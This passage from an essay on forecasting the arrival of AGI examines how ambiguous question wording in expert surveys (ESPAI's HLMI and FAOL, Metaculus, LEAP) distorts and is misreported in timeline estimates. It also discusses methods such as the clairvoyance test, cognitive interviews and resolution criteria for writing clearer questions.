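Adamczewski would rather people didn't quote a single year. For a very short summary, he suggests saying that automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. He also wants the range of opinion shown. The middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

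### The case against combining

Combining the answers makes sense only if both questions ask about the same event. If they do, the wording of each question introduces an error into that group's dates. The combined date is better than either group's if one group answered too early and the other too late, but nobody knows whether that happened. If both groups answered too early, the combined date would be too early as well.

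If the questions ask about different events, combining the answers is like asking half a group how far it is to Lyon and the other half how far it is to Marseille, then publishing the average as the distance to France. The combined curve doesn't forecast any event, so nobody could ever check whether the 2073 date was right.

The result also depends on the weights. Rough interpolation between the published points gives a 50% date of about 2070 if the two original curves are averaged equally, close to Adamczewski's 2073. At that date, the HLMI group gives a chance of about two in three and the FAOL group about one in three. If every respondent counted once, the date would be about 2060, because more people answered about HLMI. Equal weights keep the date from depending on how many people happened to answer each question, but they aren't evidence that the two questions are equally good.

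In a footnote, Adamczewski replies that anyone who refuses to combine the questions should also refuse to combine the two answer formats, fixed years and fixed probabilities, which Grace and colleagues do combine. This is a fair complaint about consistency, but everyone in the HLMI group read the same definition whichever format they got, so they were all forecasting the same event. Whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event is disputed.

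In the same footnote, Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree, since part of the range comes from wording. The variance formula gives a rough estimate of that part. Among people who saw fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the middle 70% ran from 20 to 200. If both sets of answers follow lognormal curves and count equally, the difference between the questions accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of the wait.

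That quarter comes from the questions and not from the respondents' beliefs, because respondents got their question at random. The other three-quarters combines real disagreement about AI with any differences in how people read the same question, and the survey can't separate the two. Adamczewski found that the FAOL respondents' estimates for 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near a 0% chance and the other near 100%, while the HLMI answers showed no such split. Two readings of the FAOL question, perhaps feasibility and adoption, would produce a pattern like that, and so would two camps with opposite views of AI. The difference between the answer formats probably contributed too.

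Combining the questions also hides the contradiction between them. A reader who sees only 2073 cannot tell that the group asked about the stricter milestone gave the earlier date. Adamczewski wants the separate results to remain available, but if he is right that only the headline spreads, most readers will never look at them.

### From HLMI to "human-level intelligence"

Grace notes that the paper on the first ESPAI was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so the wording of headlines about these surveys matters to many people. When the journal version of the 2023 survey came out in October 2025, the payments news site PYMNTS headlined its article *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The respondents had forecast HLMI two years earlier. The article gives the definition of HLMI and the 50% probability, but the headline omits both.

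PYMNTS also mentions the 2116 date for FAOL, but attributes it to "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". Respondents were told to ignore adoption, so the question can't have measured that lag. The explanation is appealing because it makes a contradiction look like a plausible effect of slow institutions.

*¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, from the Spanish-language news site ViveUSA, goes further. The rest of its headline promises the year in which AI will "take control", but the article explains that the survey was mainly about capabilities and that 2047 isn't the year machines will take over the world.

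AI Impacts, and not only journalists, used the phrase "human-level" for both questions. It reported their 2023 results under the heading "Timing of human-level performance". In its blog post announcing the survey, it wrote that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades. That range covers two separate forecasts, since HLMI moved 13 years earlier and FAOL moved 48. A reader who doesn't know this would probably take the range as uncertainty about a single forecast.

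Short articles can still distinguish HLMI from FAOL. VentureBeat reported HLMI as a question about tasks and FAOL as a question about occupations, and gave the definition and forecasts for each. It made a smaller mistake when it wrote that respondents "replied that" HLMI would be achieved when machines could do each task better and more cheaply. That definition came from the researchers, not the respondents.

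Headlines about trends have a further problem, because the size of a change in a forecast depends on whether it is measured as a date or as a wait. Portfolio writes that the wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. This is correct, but 8 years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier.

### Two definitions in one review

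Specialist reviews can mix up definitions too. The summary of the RAND Corporation's 2026 report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, which is close to the AI Impacts definition. The report's chapter on definitions instead gives the wording from Müller and Bostrom.

In the chapter on forecasting methods, the RAND researchers cite Grace and colleagues for the claim that median estimates differed by more than 69 years when researchers were asked about full automation of labor instead of most human professions. The phrase "most human professions" is Müller and Bostrom's wording, and the HLMI question in ESPAI, the AI Impacts survey, did not use it.

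That wording makes the 69-year gap look like an ordinary difference between an easy threshold and a hard one, so readers can't see the contradiction in the actual result.

The RAND team disclosed that language models drafted most of the prose and that people reviewed it repeatedly. The team said reviewers had to correct drafts that "conflated distinct concepts", among other faults. A model may have made this mistake too, but a person could easily have done so, since the two definitions share an acronym and the review cites both papers. The mistake doesn't affect the review's broader claim that forecasts have moved earlier under several methods and definitions. The researchers also warn in a footnote that the dates differ enormously depending on the definition.

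### Lists that merge definitions

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, last updated in 2024) lists 20 surveys on the timing of "human-level AI". According to its summary, if we "collapse a few slightly different meanings", the median dates for a 50% chance range from 2035 to 2074 across twelve surveys. But the meanings are more than slightly different. The page quotes the wording of most of the questions, including ones about a computer with intelligence "at adult human level" (1972), machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" (2005), and passing the Turing test (2009).

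The ESPAI rows in the main table give only the HLMI dates, so the range ends at 2074 even though the FAOL date was 2116. The opening summary of an older version of the AI Impacts page gave the range of the 2016 medians as 2056 to at least 2106, depending on the framing. The current page still explains this further down, but not in the summary or the table, where most readers will look.

If we put some of the list's dates in order, they seem to show a trend.

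| Survey | What machines must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | Pass the Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom's AGI conference group, 2012 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2059 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |

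Forecasts moved about 20 years later between 2012 and 2016, but the thresholds also became stricter, and the respondents changed from people at AGI conferences to authors at machine learning conferences. Either change could explain much of the apparent loss of optimism. Only the two ESPAI rows share a definition and a similar group of people, so the shift from 2061 to 2047 is the only change in the table that is easy to interpret.

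Merged lists can also contain copying errors that are hard to notice. AI Impacts gives 2022, 2040 and 2075 as the dates for the 100 most cited AI authors, but those are Müller and Bostrom's pooled dates. They reported 2024, 2050 and 2070 for this group. The mistake makes the group look ten years more optimistic about the 50% date than it was.

The 2019 survey found a 50% chance of "human-level" machine intelligence by 2060, which was not significantly different from the 2016 result for "high-level" machine intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* abbreviates both terms as HLMI and specifies which one it means only in comparisons. The 2019 definition, "almost all economically relevant tasks", sounds easier to meet than the 2016 definition, which covers every task, so the 2019 date should have been earlier if nobody's beliefs had changed. Researchers may have become more pessimistic between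 the surveys, or respondents may have paid little attention to the definition. The effect of the definition could also be too small for a survey of about 300 people to detect.

AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* suggests that the general agreement among surveys is probably mostly evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions. It also treats the agreement as some evidence of accuracy, since surveys with radically different results could not all be accurate. The argument about accuracy works only for surveys that ask the same question. Where the definitions differ, as with passing the Turing test and carrying out most human professions, matching dates may only mean that respondents gave a date they already had in mind.

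## Writing and testing questions that experts read the same way

After a survey closes, researchers usually cannot find out how each respondent read it. If they want everyone to forecast the same event, they have to act while they are drafting the question or while people are still answering it. Decision analysts, survey methodologists and ecologists have worked on this problem. Forecasting projects have added resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened.

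### The clairvoyance test

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, suggested checking a question by imagining a clairvoyant who has to answer it. She knows every observable fact about the future but makes no judgements. If she would have to ask what the questioner means, the question is not clear enough. "Will next winter in Oslo be cold?" fails, because she would ask how cold, over which months and at which thermometer. She could answer if asked whether the mean temperature at a named weather station from December to February will be below −3°C.

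"Human-level intelligence" fails immediately, and the definitions that replaced it fail less badly.

| Question | What the clairvoyant would still have to ask |
|---|---|
| "Human-level intelligence" | Which abilities, which human, at what cost, and whether the machine must resemble a person |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | How many professions are "most", how to weight them, and who is a typical human |
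| HLMI (AI Impacts) | What a task is, whether one failure among thousands matters, and how much help "unaided" allows |
| Kruel's revised question | Which scientists and programmers, how much of their work, and how close "roughly" is |

The designer still has to judge which of the gaps found by the test are worth closing, because some matter more than others. If Kruel had specified an average working programmer instead of an excellent one, the clairvoyant's date might have moved by a few years. The date for AI Impacts' HLMI could move by decades depending on whether a single task that machines still can't do means HLMI hasn't arrived.

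The clairvoyant would also struggle with AI Impacts' questions, where a machine surgeon counts even if no hospital wants one. She can see every machine anybody will build and every test anybody will run. But if nobody ever builds a machine surgeon, she can't answer, because the answer depends on what people could have done. Requiring a public demonstration would solve this, though the date would then depend partly on when somebody chooses to give one.

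Forecasters still publish predictions that fail the test. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Benaich grades his predictions every year and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them hold. By that rule, two of the previous year's ten were right, five partly right and three wrong. Lee points out that it is hard to see how anyone could grade "AGI 2027" in the same way.

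The clairvoyance test needs only a sceptical colleague and an afternoon, but the colleague may miss some readings. The test also checks only whether the question has a definite answer, and respondents may still skim the definition and forecast something else.

### Trying the question out on people

In 2002, the ecologists Helen Regan and Mark Burgman and the philosopher Mark Colyvan published a classification of uncertainty that separates uncertainty about facts from linguistic uncertainty. Linguistic uncertainty includes ambiguity, vagueness, missing detail and dependence on context, and collecting more data about the world doesn't reduce it. The classification also covers terms whose past use doesn't settle how they apply to new cases. "Human-level" is probably one of these. For decades people applied it to imaginary machines that could do everything, so nobody had to decide whether it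 covers a system that writes good software but can't load a dishwasher. Regan and her colleagues recommended deciding how such terms will be used in future.

Cognitive interviews show how people interpret a term before the survey team defines it. A researcher asks someone similar to the intended respondents to answer the draft question while thinking aloud. The researcher may also ask direct questions, such as "What did you take 'task' to mean?" or "Which occupations did you have in mind?" After perhaps ten interviews, the team rewrites the question and tests it again. Each interview takes up to an hour of a specialist's time, plus the time to analyse it.

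A small round finds common misreadings and often misses rare ones. If a share p of respondents misread a question, the chance that at least one of n interviewees does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten interviews, the chance of seeing a given misreading at least once is 89% if it affects one person in five, 65% if it affects one in ten and 40% if it affects one in twenty. The interviews can't show how common a misreading is. People also read more carefully when they have to explain a question to a researcher than when they fill in a form on their own, so some problems appear only in the real survey. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute vetted a LEAP question about how many hours American schoolchildren would spend using AI teaching tools in class, but had to drop it from the analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways.

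After respondents give a forecast, survey designers can also ask all of them how they interpreted the question. A comment box is easy to add, but somebody has to read and sort the comments. LEAP asks for written reasons with its forecasts, and collected 1.7 million words of them in its first three surveys. A short list of interpretations to tick is quicker to analyse, and would let researchers calculate how much of the spread in dates comes from differences in interpretation. But some respondents will have had no definite interpretation in mind and will make one up when asked, perhaps one that fits the date they have just given.

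### Splitting the question and varying its wording

A designer can avoid a broad phrase by asking for separate dates for its components, such as programming, housework and reading a contract. Each question is easier to define, and Hayes or Uther could have answered them without accepting that intelligence has levels. But the survey gets longer, and the component dates don't determine when AI will have all the abilities. Suppose a respondent gives each of four abilities an 80% chance of arriving by 2040. If the abilities depend on the same breakthrough, the chance of having all four could be as high as 80%. If they are independent, it is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and it could be as low as 20% if progress on one tends to come at the expense of the others. A researcher who wants the date for all four has to ask for it separately.

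Randomly assigning respondents to different wordings, as AI Impacts did for HLMI and FAOL, shows whether the wording changes the answers. This method needs many respondents to detect small differences. With two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between their averages is twice the margin of error on the average of all respondents together. ESPAI had thousands of respondents, which was enough, but a panel of about 300 experts could detect only fairly large effects. Even a clear effect doesn't show which wording people understood as intended.

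### Discussion between rounds

Burgman and other researchers later built the concern with language into the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a method for questioning small groups of experts. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate, with reasons. The experts then see one another's anonymous estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, partly to find out whether they have understood the question differently. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree on a number.

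Discussion would have helped with Kruel's revised question, where Hall and Wang gave almost the same dates but had different machines in mind. A facilitator would have discovered this quickly by asking both men to describe the machine. They could then have agreed on one reading and answered again, or the facilitator could have written two questions.

The method takes a lot of work because every group needs a facilitator and two rounds of answers. The 2023 ESPAI would have needed well over a hundred groups, and different groups might have interpreted the questions differently unless the facilitators used the same written definition. A confident speaker can also change people's minds about AI while explaining what a word means. The private second estimate reduces the pressure to conform, but it doesn't show whether people changed their answers because they reinterpreted the question or because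 they changed their minds about AI, so the facilitator has to ask.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus is a public forecasting site where anyone can enter a probability distribution for an event and revise it later. Its forecasters choose to take part, so its medians don't represent expert opinion, but its questions have detailed resolution criteria. Metaculus user Anthony (2020) wrote *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A companion question drops the word "weakly". Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the companion question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which quotes part of the Metaculus criteria. Both Metaculus questions require one unified system to meet every criterion, whereas AI Impacts' definition of HLMI allows a collection of specialised machines.

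| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner silver prize, once awarded in a chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Exams | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams |
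| Practical skill | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car, and solving 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |

A clairvoyant would need far less clarification to answer these questions than to answer one about "human-level intelligence", though she might still ask who the judges are and how often a system must pass to do so "reliably". Forecasters therefore have roughly the same event in mind when they answer each question, and the median forecasts for the two questions differ by years.

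| Date of listing | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Undated, later than June 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The undated Metaculus listing shows 682 comments on the weakly general question, compared with 617 in the June listing, so it is newer than the June listing and probably newer than the July one. Its forecast dates are about one year earlier than July's for weakly general AI and about two years earlier for general AI.

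The medians were 50 months apart in July and 38 months apart in the later listing. Much of the gap probably comes from a real difference between the events, since assembling a model car requires a robot and no task in the weakly general question does. A journalist who wrote "Metaculus expects AGI in 2028" and another who wrote "in 2032" would both have reported the site's forecasts correctly.

The criteria may also have affected the trend. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was April 2027 in August 2025 and had moved 16 months later by July 2026, although AI systems had improved a great deal. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI progress, or they may have noticed how awkward the criteria are. For example, the system must have had fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. Many language models have probably seen more, since companies train them on much of the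 internet, and outsiders can't easily check. Someone must also run the tests and announce the result. If nobody has a reason to make a modern system play a 1980s video game, the date can slip for years after such systems become able to play it.

### LEAP and its panel of judges

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the first three surveys. In total, 339 experts answered at least one of them: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The surveys are roughly monthly and have five or six questions each, and experts receive $2,000 for a full year. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on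 each of the first three surveys, nearly three times as long as AI Impacts expected ESPAI to take.

The institute writes resolution criteria for most questions, partly to score forecasts later and partly to leave less room for different readings. It uses outside data where it can. For a question about the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the criteria specify who reports the score and what happens if the problems change or leak into a model's training data. If no adequate data exist, panelists estimate the true value on the resolution date. Accurate forecasters can win prizes, and the scoring rules reward people, on average, for reporting what they believe.

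No dataset will show when AGI has arrived, so the institute relied on its panel's judgment. In its April and May 2026 survey, it asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under its strict definition, an AGI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Respondents also gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it happens.

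| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of majority agreement before 2100 (median) | 80% | 80% |
| Year of agreement, if it happens (median) | 2050 | 2047 |

Experts also gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it happens this century. With an 80% chance that it happens this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. If we interpolate between the published years, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is the date to compare with a 50% date from ESPAI, though it is rough because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast. The institute's heading for the result leaves out the condition and gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050".

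The Forecasting Research Institute gave a second definition of AGI in a footnote to the post announcing these results. It defines AGI as the first commercial system to outperform "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard of skill, but "vast majority" could leave out whole occupations. The footnote may be left over from another question or draft, and readers who see only it will have a different event in mind.

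The panel question passes the clairvoyance test because a clairvoyant could look up how the panelists vote, even if they vote foolishly. Respondents have a harder job, because they must forecast both what AI will be able to do and how the panelists will apply the definition to it. A respondent who expects AGI in 2040 and then ten years of argument about whether it counts should give the same answer, 2050, as one who expects AGI in 2050 and immediate agreement. The institute has also planned its surveys only until 2028, so respondents have to imagine who would be voting in the 2060s.

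### Three scenarios for 2030

In its first survey, LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as best matching AI progress at the end of 2030. The question came with about three pages of instructions and description. A capability counts if AI can match the reliability of 2025 professionals at no more than their cost, whether or not anybody uses it.

| Scenario | Freelance software jobs | Robots at home |
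|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles about half of those that take a person eight hours | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help |
| Moderate | AI handles almost all of those that take up to five days | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people and without help |
| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Do this in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing as well |

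On average, experts gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid scenario 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. With no option below it, respondents who expected little progress might raise their estimates to fit the scale. One of the report's authors replied that others would see the slow scenario as barely an improvement on current systems, and that some people thought AI had already achieved it. Murphy and colleagues had summarised the slow scenario as progress that will "plateau at close-to-current levels", which is hard to reconcile with the household robots it describes.

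So people read the text in at least two incompatible ways, even though it was far more detailed than any definition in ESPAI. Part of the disagreement is about what AI could do in 2025, which is a question of fact. The team had tested a section on current capabilities but left it out to keep the survey short. The scenarios also combine abilities that may not advance together. Two panelists who agree about 2030 could choose different scenarios if one gives more weight to software and the other to robots.

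Bouchard argued that measuring the effect of the scenarios requires showing some respondents a different version. The author agreed that framing matters and said that LEAP was including experiments on it, but defended the question. The author argued that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that a fuller set of scenarios would tire respondents and make their answers worse.

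The dispute that led to a correction was about the 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported it as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario, but respondents had forecast a share of votes. Bouchard compared this with an election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Later, titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the difference with numbers much like these. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

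0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

LEAP scores this type of question by squared error, so her best answer is 36%. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely. If she misread the question as asking for her own probability of rapid progress, she would answer 23%.

The average share equals the probability that a panelist picked at random will choose "rapid". That would match the respondent's own probability of rapid progress only in special cases, such as when she expects every panelist to vote correctly. She also had to imagine who would be voting. The criteria described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but the experts who answered the first three surveys were 22% computer scientists and 20% economists.

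By early December 2025, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This describes the question correctly, but respondents may have understood it differently when they answered. According to titotal, one superforecaster wrote that he had misread the question himself, and titotal thinks many others probably did too. If so, the 23% mixes vote shares with personal probabilities, and the published average isn't enough to separate them. The correction also doesn't address the possible effect of the scenario texts.

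The team asked about votes because it can check in 2030 how panelists vote, but can't check objectively which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will call any future "rapid". Asking him to predict his colleagues' votes separates his own view from theirs, and the institute can reward him for accuracy. A reader of titotal's post added that researchers often ask people about others because it can produce more honest answers. Karger also thought the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

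Asking only how the panel will vote still doesn't show what the respondent believes. Someone who expects rapid progress but distrusts the panel can give the same percentage as someone who doubts rapid progress but expects the panel to exaggerate it. titotal suggested asking respondents for their own probability of each scenario, then how likely the panel is to choose it, and perhaps what share would agree with them if it came true. The institute could score the answers about the panel and report the personal probabilities separately. This would add work for respondents in a survey where one question already came with pages of description.

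### What precise questions leave out

Metaculus's general AI question is precise, but few people care whether a machine can build a model car. They care about broad ability, which the question's author hoped a machine would need to pass all the tests. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether a system will pass without it. Traders put the chance at 76%, though apparently only seven people took part. The market's creator will resolve it by whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so the result depends on one person's judgement of the vague term that the criteria were meant to replace.

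Longer definitions can bring the criteria closer to what people care about, but respondents may not read them. AI Impacts' HLMI definition takes a few seconds to read, yet many respondents seem to have answered about something easier than HLMI. The LEAP scenarios were far more detailed, and an experienced forecaster still answered the wrong question. titotal noted that the text did not repeat the question after the scenarios. Repeating it would have been an easy improvement.

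If a panel judges the outcome, the question can be short and ask about the broad idea, because the panelists will settle the details when they vote. Like forecasters now, they will have to decide what counts as a separate task or a mainly non-physical occupation, but they will have the advantage of seeing real systems. Different panelists may still apply different standards. Forecasters who want to be accurate must guess those standards, so uncertainty about meaning becomes part of the forecast.

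The report author who replied to Bouchard doubted that any single question could meet every reasonable requirement, and described LEAP as a portfolio of questions. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on METR software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Experts also expected that, at the end of 2026, the longest tasks an AI could complete at that success rate would take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so respondents were already close to an answer. They may have to wait until the middle of the century for an answer to the AGI question. The institute's broadest question compares AI's impact by 2040 with the impact of earlier technologies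 such as credit cards, electricity and agriculture. The institute calls this question inherently subjective and doesn't plan to score it.
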